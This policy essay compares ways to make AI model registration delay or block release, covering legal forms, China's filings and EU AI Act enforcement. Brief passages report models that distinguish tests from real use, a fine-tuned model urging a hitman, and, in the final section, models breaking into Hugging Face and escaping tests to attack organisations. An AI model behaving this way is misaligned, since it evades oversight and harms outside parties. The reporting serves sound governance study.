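# Registration of the largest AI models as a condition of release

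## What registering an AI model means and where the idea came from

Registration of an AI model is a legal duty to enter the model in a government register before anyone may supply or use it. In the mildest form, the developer only has to tell the government what it has built and may then release it. Under a stronger version, the government could refuse to register the model, or suspend its registration later, until the developer shows that it understands the model well enough. A July 2023 proposal set out the mild form and deliberately omitted several things that the stronger version needs.

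### Frontier models, training and deployment

Either version would apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level yet built. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use the term slightly more narrowly in *Frontier AI Regulation*, for highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows what a model can do.

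A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large network of numbers called parameters. Software turns a user's text into numbers, runs them through the network and turns the result back into text. To train such a model, a developer usually starts by having it predict the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of writing. The computer makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

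An AI model learns its rules through a training procedure that people write, without anyone writing the rules themselves. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) contrasts this with an aircraft's autopilot, whose failures engineers can trace to code that a person wrote. A trained model has no such line of code, and its behavior can be strange. In one experiment she cites, researchers further trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code, and it then advised users unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

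Developers keep working on a model after its initial training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied at this stage. A registered model may therefore keep changing after the first filing.

Deployment means making a model available for use. In external deployment, outsiders use the model through a chatbot or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. A developer can also publish the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can copy and run. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the line between development and deployment is blurry in practice, because developers often use a model internally and try it on small groups before wide release, and they may never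 release some models.

### The July 2023 proposal

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 prompted many proposals for regulating AI, and licensing was prominent among them. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the development of advanced AI. At the same hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham supported "an agency that issues a license and can take it away" (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, 2023).

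Two months later, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed much less. Hadfield had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the piece, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company. They wanted each country to set up a national register of large generative models, with a threshold just above OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest model then available. In the United States, a secure office inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register at first.

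Developers would have to confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but they would keep the model and its data files. Developers who gave an inadequate or deceptive description would face substantial penalties, with removal from the register as the minimum. It would also be illegal for companies, individuals or government bodies to deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

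Hadfield and colleagues distinguished their proposal from the draft of the European Union's AI Act then under discussion. That draft put details of models in a public database and attached further obligations. The register they proposed would keep filings confidential and carry no other substantive requirements "at this point," though they wrote that it would be the foundation for licensing if policymakers later saw a need for it.

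### Why a register, and why of models

Hadfield's 2026 paper explains the reasoning behind the proposal. It starts from the idea that governments can tax or regulate only what they can identify and record, a condition she calls *legibility*, using a term from James Scott's work on the modern state. Early states mapped plots of land and imposed surnames for this reason. Modern states register companies, so that plaintiffs know where to serve legal papers. They also register vehicles, each with its own identification number, as well as medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings.

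Hadfield argues that AI did not need its own register until about 2022. A bank that used AI to score borrowers, or a company that built it into a medical device, was already known to some regulator, and the AI came to the regulator's attention as part of the product. She gives three reasons why this no longer works.

Newer models are general-purpose. People can build almost anything on top of them, so there is no fixed list of products to watch. But the model is itself a commercial product that a company designs and sells. She compares it to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the appliances that run on it.

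Scientists also have no theory that explains why these models work or predicts which abilities will appear as developers make them larger. A drug company can use biology and statistics to decide which risks to test for and how, but an AI developer has no comparable science to draw on.

Companies use trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements to keep secret how they build the most advanced AI models. Private companies also make cars and medical devices, but a regulator can buy one, take it apart and test it. Patents, which protected many earlier technologies, require the inventor to publish how the invention works. University researchers cannot afford to reproduce the largest models, and even companies that publish a model's parameters often keep the training data and methods to themselves.

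Governments cannot judge a dispute that divides the leading scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, finds the idea ridiculous. A register would let a government act without first deciding who is right. This is also why Hadfield sets her threshold at the point where the state can no longer see what is going on. She takes no position on whether danger begins there.

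As a case for disclosure this seems strong to me-free inspection by either camp, since it asks neither to concede anything about risk.

[Correction: the paragraph just above is garbled. Please replace it with the next sentence.]

The argument makes a strong case for disclosure, since it asks neither camp to concede anything about risk.

It gives less support to anything firmer. Filing can reveal what a developer has kept secret, but if the developer cannot explain its model's behaviour, the government will not learn the explanation from the register. The government still gains something, because an office that receives every developer's filings can compare them, while the companies can only guess at what their rivals have built.

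*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which Cuéllar co-wrote, is more doubtful. Someone has to check the filings, and for AI that may require in-depth audits that a regulator has neither the staff nor the authority to carry out. The paper cites the US register of clinical trials, where a study found that almost 55% of a sample violated reporting rules. Officials had avoided punishing anyone, although the law allows fines of thousands of dollars a day. The paper argues that registration is most clearly useful when it informs a decision the government has to make.

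### An off-switch without a standard

The 2023 proposal contains no such decision about safety, and Hadfield's 2026 paper repeats that developers would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a detailed design that Hadfield co-wrote, goes further and rejects licensing outright for an early register. It argues that licensing works in mature industries, where people understand the risks and know how to reduce them. Safety tests for AI were still immature, it argues, so a licence would slow releases and enforce behaviour whose effects nobody understood well. It proposes making safety tests a condition of entry to the register once better ones exist.

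Yet Hadfield also writes that registration can work as an "off-switch." Because buyers would have to check that a model is on the register, suspending its entry would quickly halt its lawful use. In her example, a developer discloses a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet tested for, and the government could then suspend those developers' models too.

This is a big change from 2023, when removal from the register was a penalty for a bad filing. Here a developer could file fully and honestly and still lose its registration because of a judgement about risk. Hadfield's only standard for that judgement is that the risks be "significant enough," and she does not say what the developer would have to show to be registered again.

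Suspension also comes after release, when copies of a model may already have spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A regulator that suspended such a model could make further use unlawful but could not recover the copies.

### What the stronger version has to add

A legislature that wanted to delay a model's release until its developer understood it would have to define adequate understanding and require the developer to provide evidence of it. It would also have to require the regulator to review that evidence before release. The regulator would need the power to refuse approval on stated grounds, and the developer would need a way to reapply.

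A paper by Anderljung and colleagues, published in the same month as the register proposal, supplied much of this. Its 24 authors included Hadfield and several employees of AI companies, though the paper states that not every author endorses every claim. It paired registration and reporting with safety standards and a means of enforcing them. Developers would assess a model for dangerous capabilities and for how well they can control it, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide whether and how to deploy it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. One means of enforcement is a deployment licence, which a developer would obtain and keep by showing that it meets the standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it.

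They thought licensing would suit only the highest-risk activities and could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also conceded that no comprehensive set of tests existed to put the standards into practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has since become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected before release.

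McKernon and colleagues saw weak tests as a reason not to require licenses. A supporter of the stronger version can start from the same fact and conclude that developers should not release a model they cannot show to be safe. The two sides disagree about who should bear the risk when a model's safety is uncertain, and better information about the models will not settle that.

A practical objection is that developers can learn some things about a model only from its use. Anderljung and colleagues describe gradual release to limited groups as a key way of finding out what models can do, and they mention a user who discovered, years after GPT-3's release, that a single odd string of characters made it malfunction. A rule that barred all use until the developer understood the model would keep the developer from gathering some of the evidence needed to comply. That is probably a reason to allow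 limited releases before a general one, though a limited release carries some risk too.

### From notification to approval

The legal forms differ most usefully in what happens when the regulator does nothing.

| Legal form | What it requires | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells the government about the model | The developer may release it regardless |
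| Registration | The developer enters the model in a register before supply or use | Release is lawful once the entry is complete |
| Registration with a waiting period | The developer files, then holds the model back for a fixed time | Release becomes lawful when the time runs out |
| Approval, or licensing | The developer obtains the regulator's consent before release | The model stays unreleased |

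President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained models above a certain size and to share the results of some safety tests. It did not make release depend on either, and the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025.

A law can add a power of suspension to any scheme that uses a register or a licence. Suspension withdraws a model's registration and makes further supply or use unlawful. A waiting period on its own only gives the regulator time. If the regulator can also suspend a model during that period, it can prevent the first release, but it has to act before the period ends. Under an approval scheme, the developer has to persuade the regulator, and an understaffed office can block a model by being slow.

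The name a statute uses is a poor guide to which of these it creates. Guha and colleagues describe registration as typically a "check-the-box activity" and licensing as a review that comes before permission, but they add that one can turn into the other. For pesticides, one of Hadfield's precedents, the US Environmental Protection Agency calls its procedure registration, but it is effectively approval, because the agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before deciding whether to allow it.

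A single register can also hold products that face different rules. All medical device makers in the United States must register and list what they sell. Devices in the lowest risk class face only general controls after they reach the market, while some riskier devices need approval before they can be sold.

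## Choosing how registration delays or blocks a release

A legislature that wants registration to delay or block a model's release must decide who has to act before release, who has to prove what, and what happens while the regulator has not made a decision. Laws on securities, chemicals, pesticides and drugs differ on these points. US drug law and US chemicals law both became stricter after people were disappointed with the original rules.

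### Registration that is complete on filing

In the lightest arrangement, the developer supplies the required information and may release the model once the registry entry is complete. It doesn't have to persuade anyone that the model is safe, and the regulator doesn't have to do anything for the release to go ahead.

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, comes close to this for most substances. McKernon and colleagues describe it as covering every substance that a company makes in the EU or imports in amounts above one tonne a year. The company must state what the substance is and how people use it, and must supply safety and toxicological data. Under the principle of "no data, no market", the company may not make or import the substance without a registration. The required data and testing increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. An AI register could similarly require more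 evidence as a model's training compute or number of users rises.

The weakness is that the European Chemicals Agency first checks only that each required item is present. The regulation excludes the quality of the data from this check. The agency later examines a share of the filings thoroughly, and it has often found required data missing. An AI developer could likewise attach a poor study of its model and still complete its registration.

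Even so, a duty to file can change behaviour. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. They also suggest that developers could register their planned tests, data and measures before release, which would make the results harder to manipulate.

### Release first, suspension later

A law can let a developer release its model on the day it files and let the regulator suspend it later. The model then stays on the market unless the regulator notices a problem, gathers evidence and proves its case. In the meantime, the developer keeps selling the model and customers come to depend on it.

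US securities law contains a well-developed power of this kind. A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can suspend that statement at any time with a "stop order" if it finds that the filing misstates or omits a material fact. It must first give notice and offer a hearing within fifteen days. The order ends once the company has corrected the statement. The SEC can also demand books and papers and question people under oath, and it can issue a stop order solely because a company obstructs the examination.

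That last rule would be worth copying for AI, where the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The main ground for a stop order would suit AI less well, because it concerns only whether the filing is true and complete. A company may sell shares in a terrible business if it describes the business accurately. On the same ground, a regulator could stop an AI developer that hid a dangerous test result, but not one that reported it. To allow a stop order in both cases, a legislature would have to add a ground about the model itself.

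Drug regulation shows the danger of relying on action after release. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the shipments, but more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) tells this story to introduce a detailed approval scheme for AI.

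Salvador argues that a regulator with the power to recall a product also controls its release, and is therefore in effect an approval regulator. I doubt this holds for AI.

The Federal Aviation Administration could ground Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024 because it knew where they were, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. A recall also requires the regulator to make a case, while an approval rule puts that burden on the developer.

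### A waiting period

In 1938, after the 1937 deaths, Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required trials of whether the drug worked. In a system like the 1938 one, the developer has to file and wait, but may release the model unless the regulator finds a reason to object before the deadline.

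Securities law sets the waiting period at 20 days. If a company amends its filing before then, the 20 days normally start again. The SEC can block a filing that is plainly incomplete or inaccurate until the company fixes it, but it must give notice within ten days of the filing. While the filing is blocked, the company may not even offer the shares for sale.

Companies usually give up their right to the automatic date by including a "delaying amendment", a sentence that postpones the start of sales until the SEC declares the filing effective. Skadden's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Publishes Guidance* (2023) explains that a company can restore the 20-day rule by filing an amendment without that sentence.

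That option mattered in 2025, when a government shutdown closed the SEC's reviewing division. Companies filed over 900 registration statements during the shutdown (Morrison, 2025, *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*). Gibson Dunn's *Post-Shutdown Guidance for Registration Statements* confirms that the shutdown lasted 43 days and that filings without the delaying sentence still took effect after 20 days. The companies remained liable for false statements, according to Winston & Strawn's *Back in Business*, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warned that SEC staff might review the filings later. Under an approval rule, all of those companies would have had to wait for the staff to return.

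An AI developer may be less willing than a share issuer to give up an automatic release date. Investors can sue an issuer over a bad filing, and the issuer benefits from settling the SEC's questions first. A developer racing a rival might release on the first lawful day. A legislature should therefore choose a period long enough for a real review, without counting on developers to extend it.

US law on new chemicals shows a deeper problem. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The company had to submit the test data it already had, but it did not have to run tests before filing. The EPA could extend the period to 180 days. If the agency had not acted when the period ended, the company could begin production.

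The EPA thus had to find grounds for concern about substances that might have been barely tested, and the less testing a company had done, the less evidence the agency had for an objection. An AI regulator that had to prove danger would face the same problem, and the developer that understood its model least would often be the hardest to stop. A waiting period can avoid this problem only if the law makes missing evidence a sufficient reason to object.

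### Approval before release

Since Congress changed the chemicals rule in 2016, the EPA has had to reach a finding on every new chemical before production may start. If it finds that a chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If the EPA lacks the information for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order that restricts or bans the chemical as far as needed until the information is available.

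This is probably the closest existing model for a rule that developers must understand their AI models well enough. The regulator can act because nobody knows enough to tell whether the product is dangerous, without having to show that it is. An order can also permit limited production under conditions, instead of fully allowing or blocking it.

The drawback is delay. The EPA still has 90 days, with the same possible extension, but if it misses the deadline, the company can no longer go ahead with the chemical. The agency has to refund the company's fee and finish the review. It has often missed the deadline since the reform. A refund is a weak remedy for a company whose product is held up, and it would mean almost nothing to the developer of a frontier model.

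Pesticide registration is in effect a form of approval, and the burden of proof is on the applicant throughout. The company must supply the data the EPA needs to conclude that the product will not cause unreasonable harm in normal use. US law also lets the EPA register a product conditionally, so that it can be sold while the company completes some of the required studies. For AI, a conditional registration could allow release to a limited group and expire unless the developer supplied the missing evidence. This would partly answer the objection that developers learn some things about a model only from its use.

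The wait for approval can vary widely, as drug reviews show. Guha and colleagues report a median of 2.8 years for applications between 1986 and 1992, compared with 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Researchers suspect that reviewers saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. If a legislature shortens an approval deadline without adding staff, its reviewers may also rely on less evidence.

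### One incomplete filing under each form

Suppose a developer files to register a new model but leaves out the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The regulator formally objects on day 30, and the developer sends the results on day 90. The waiting period is 90 days and starts again when the missing results arrive. A suspension takes about fifteen days to arrange.

| Legal form | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
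|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete on filing | Release is unlawful because an item is missing | Release is still unlawful | The filing is complete and release is lawful | The model is on the market |
| Release first, suspension later | The model is on the market | The model stays on the market until the hearing | The suspension, in force since about day 45, ends | The model is on the market |
| Waiting period | The developer must wait | The objection blocks release | A new 90 days begin | Release is lawful unless the regulator has objected again |
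| Approval | The developer must wait | The developer must wait | The regulator can begin a full review | Release is lawful only if the regulator has said yes |

If nobody at the agency opens the file and the developer never completes it, release becomes lawful on day 90 under the waiting period but never becomes lawful under approval. Where registration must be complete on filing, release would be illegal from the start, but no official would be trying to stop it. Where release comes before registration, the model would stay on the market throughout.

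The results that arrive on day 90 may also be alarming. If registration requires only a complete filing, the developer can still release the model. A suspension would continue only if the law let the regulator act on the danger as well as the omission. Under the waiting period, the regulator would have until day 180 to build a case against release. Under approval, the developer would have to explain why the model was safe despite the results.

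*Administrative Law*, a case note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a company that amended its securities filing so often that it had not taken effect after nearly three months. The company then tried to withdraw the filing. The SEC refused, held a hearing and issued a stop order that marked the filing as unreliable, and a court upheld the decision. An AI law should say whether a developer can withdraw a filing once the regulator starts asking questions. If withdrawal is allowed, a developer might hide a bad result and keep using the model internally.

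### Salvador's five-phase scheme

Salvador proposes a full system for approving AI models, based mainly on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. This would be a large change in US policy. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and, according to the Hoover Institution, expressly ruled out interpreting it as authorising mandatory licensing.

The scheme covers models that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations, a level no model had reached when Salvador wrote. A hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration, oversees each project in five phases, and the developer must pass a checkpoint before moving to the next phase.

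1. **Ideation.** The developer discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much computing it expects to use. Projects below the threshold normally leave the process here, though the agency may keep one with an unusual design.

2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the application. Salvador puts a checkpoint this early because a thief who copies a trained model gets nearly everything the developer paid for, even if the developer never releases it.

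3. **Training.** The developer tests partly trained versions against its predictions. If the model turns out much more capable than expected, the board can require stronger security or pause the training. Meanwhile the agency and the developer agree on a list of safety requirements for release and a plan of tests to show that the model meets them.

4. **Showing and checking compliance.** The developer runs the tests and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If the model falls short, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or ask to release it for a narrower use.

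5. **After release.** The agency's approval lists the permitted uses, and all others are illegal. The developer keeps testing the model and reporting incidents. The agency inspects, and can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the approval.

Because each checkpoint needs the agency's consent, a slow agency can stop a project before training as well as before release. Salvador tries to limit the delay by having the agency and the developer write the safety requirements during the months of training, and by letting developers submit results as they get them.

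Salvador accepts that a developer may be unable to explain why a model performed unexpectedly. The developer can still restore confidence by making better predictions from then on, or by arguing that the new abilities are no cause for concern. Accurate prediction is a useful test because the regulator can score it. But a developer could predict a model's test results quite well and still not know how the model would behave in a situation the tests left out.

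A regulator that depends on the applicant's evidence can follow every step of its approval process and still approve a dangerous product. Salvador recounts that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement and, during certification, concealed what it knew about unsafe systems.

### Whether a regulator could run it

Guha and colleagues doubt that a government could run an AI licensing system well. Their most serious objection is that it is hard to say in advance what standard a general-purpose model should meet. Crash tests work because they imitate the crashes that cars actually have, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use for a test to imitate.

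Salvador's answer is to write requirements for each planned setting and add special ones for unusual features, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. This could work for a model that only a company's own engineers use. It helps much less with a public chatbot, whose planned setting includes nearly anything a person might ask. Salvador concedes most of this point, rating both writing a sufficient list of requirements and showing that a model meets them as "deep" difficulties, meaning that approval cannot succeed without significant further work.

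The objection is stronger against some legal forms than others. A regulator can check whether a filing is complete, or suspend a false one, without a general standard of safety, but it needs such a standard to approve a model or object to one as too dangerous. This supports the order that McKernon and colleagues propose, in which the duty to file comes first.

Developers update their models often, sometimes to fix a fault, and requiring a new approval for every update would delay repairs. Guha and colleagues point to an FDA practice for medical devices that contain AI, in which the first approval also covers a plan of limited later changes, but not use in a new setting or on a different group of patients. Salvador would have developers notify the agency of safety fixes and repeat some tests while the model stays available. A sensible rule might combine the two by permitting repairs in advance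 and requiring a new review for changes that make the model notably more capable.

The agency would also need enough expert staff, and Guha and colleagues warn that setting up the agency and its standards could take months or years. They note that one website hosted more than 120,000 AI models. Salvador replies that a high compute threshold would leave only a few models to review. That answer is good as long as compute is a good measure of capability, but better methods let developers do more with less computing, and Salvador rates the resulting decay of the threshold as a deep problem.

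Finally, licensing may protect the companies that can afford it. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and they worry that large AI companies would gain influence over the rules. Salvador regards the burden on small firms as a shallow problem. This seems right for models above the threshold, since a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably pay for a review. The objection is stronger for outside researchers, who find many faults by using models freely. If a licensing law restricted their access, the regulator could end up knowing less about the models it approves.

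## Rules in force in China, the European Union and US states

China runs something close to an approval scheme for AI models and completed almost 500 filings in the first ten months of 2026. It judges a model mainly by whether its answers are acceptable to the state. The European Union lets a developer release a model without permission but gives officials strong powers to intervene. The laws of New York, California and Illinois rely on disclosure, and none of them lets an official refuse a model because it is unsafe.

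### China's two filings

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to make two filings. It files its algorithms with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues call this a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

In China, algorithm filing came first, and McKernon and colleagues trace it to 2021 rules aimed at recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos on TikTok. Within 10 days of launch, the provider must submit its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment. Later rules extended the duty to synthetic media and then to generative AI. Because the deadline falls after launch, algorithm filing on its own notifies the government but does not delay release.

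Only the second procedure delays a release. It rests on the Interim Measures of July 2023, which XJTLU, a university in Suzhou, describes as China's first legislation specific to generative AI. A company has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could shape what people think or move them to act together. The model's size doesn't matter, so a company has to file for a small model behind a popular chatbot but not for a much larger one that it never offers to the public.

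The provider first conducts a security assessment of its training data and its model's answers. It submits the results through the local internet regulator, and the filing is complete only when the national CAC accepts it and adds the service to a published list. The product must then prominently display the model's name and filing number. A company that builds an app on another provider's filed model registers only with the local office.

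A customer or an app store can check the displayed number without knowing anything about AI, which is part of what Hadfield wanted from a register.

China's registration procedure appears to work as approval, much like pesticide registration in the United States, because if the regulator does nothing, the provider has no number to display and can't lawfully launch. The government doesn't call it a licence, and its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record.

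How long a filing takes depends on the office. Beijing officials said at a press conference in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance for companies had cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials were promoting their own service, and companies elsewhere may wait longer. Beijing had completed 216 filings by then, more than any other city or province.

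The number of generative AI services on file in China has grown quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had 1,245 services on file, and local offices had registered 955 apps that use them, according to the CAC's latest count, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. The pace also rose during 2026, from 48 services added in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, to 133 in September and October.

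### What the Chinese assessment measures

Providers carry out the security assessment using a content standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in early 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks under five headings. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", and the others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

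The 2024 document also sets test sizes and pass rates. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. Another 500 are questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. These include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that avoids politics altogether also fails. People must also check at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable.

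These requirements all concern what goes into the model and what comes out. A provider can reach the pass marks by filtering users' questions and the model's replies, without knowing why the model produced the replies it had to filter. A model could also pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That margin may be reasonable for rude or politically awkward replies, but it is hardly reasonable for instructions on making a weapon.

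McKernon and colleagues take a similar view, describing the Chinese register as primarily a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. The rate of filings suggests the same. In September and October the CAC completed more than two a day, including filings for assistants that run on phones. No regulator could study the inner workings of models at that rate, but it can compare test results with a pass mark.

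China shows that a state can hold back large numbers of AI products, which critics of licensing have doubted. It divides the work between local and national offices and applies lighter requirements to apps built on a model that has already been filed. Its fixed standard probably matters most, because a regulator that had to judge whether a developer understood its model could have the same offices but would have no such standard to apply.

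The register also leaves out many AI products. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first phase of a 2026 clean-up campaign, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million items of illegal content. The number of products was more than six times the number of services and apps on the official lists. Many of them had presumably never filed, though some may have filed and then broken other rules.

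### How a model reaches the European market

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training compute reaches a set threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may therefore give notice while the model is still in training.

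The developer may argue that its model is an exception to the systemic-risk classification, but the model keeps the classification if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model it hasn't been notified of, and it publishes a list of all models with systemic risk. The list resembles a register, but at this stage the EU has a notification scheme, and a developer doesn't have to wait for its model to be listed before releasing it.

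The Act requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives most of the detail on how to do so. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply, though following it isn't conclusive proof. A signatory writes a safety framework that sets out in advance how it will measure each risk and what level it will accept. Before release, it must identify the risks, test the model, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If it isn't, the developer must hold the model back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

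The Code contains a rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks, but the developer applies that rule using criteria it wrote itself.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, learns the outcome from a Model Report. Much of what the report must contain would belong in a filing under a stricter law:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it, and the principles it should follow
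- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail
- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each test
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or the developer's reasons for not using one

The EU rules come closer than the Chinese assessment to requiring developers to show what they understand about their models. A developer must state its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model, and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It must also tell the AI Office about changes that affect how well its safeguards work, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder to follow. But it doesn't have to explain what inside the model produces its behaviour, and could complete every part of the report from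 tests and monitoring alone.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough developers adopt it.

The EU timetable favours release, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve any of the steps. A developer that learns on 1 March that its model will cross the compute threshold has until 15 March to notify the Commission. If it notifies on the last day, it must finalise its safety framework by 12 April, and in any case at least two weeks before release. It can then release the model on 1 June and deliver the Model Report the same day. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version explains why the developer went ahead with the release.

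After release, a signatory updates the report when the report's justification weakens, and generally updates it at least every six months for its most capable models. If a deliberate change to a model calls for an update, the signatory must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. It also reports serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

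### What the Commission can do to stop one

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. *Article 92* of the Act lets it evaluate a model when a developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) specifies what access this involves. The European Commission can ask for the model's parameters and source code, and for access up to the level of the developer's own employees. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluation, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare later models for them.

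Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission and the developer can also agree on safety commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

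These powers mostly apply after a model is on the market, so the EU scheme most closely resembles one in which developers release first and regulators can suspend the model later. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health or safety. These measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a violation.

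This is the only provision in force in Europe or the US states that clearly lets an official block a frontier model before release on grounds of danger. But it fits poorly with the reporting timetable, because the Model Report, the document most likely to reveal the danger, can arrive on release day or three weeks later. To act sooner, the Commission would have to rely on the notification, the safety framework, its own requests for information, or whatever the developer volunteered in conversation.

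The Commission would also need an apparent violation of the AI Act. The EPA can restrict a new chemical because there is too little information to judge it, but the AI Act has no equally direct rule. The Commission might get a similar result by arguing that a developer with a poor understanding of its model hasn't met the Act's requirement to assess risks properly. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument if the developer had run every standard test.

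A developer whose launch was stopped by an interim measure might challenge the Commission's power to order it. Article 93 of the AI Act refers to requests, while the power to order interim measures appears in a regulation that the Commission adopted to set out procedures. The developer could argue that a procedural regulation can't create such a power. The Commission would presumably answer that an emergency order is part of enforcing duties the Act already contains.

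The AI Office intends to start with technical dialogue, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in its published answers to developers. The Commission says it may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

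Staffing also limits the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Unlike in China, a staff shortage at the AI Office does not delay releases.

### The first European cases

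The first test of the Commission's powers concerns conduct during testing, before any question of release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. By mid-October the AI Office was looking into both companies, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the rules.

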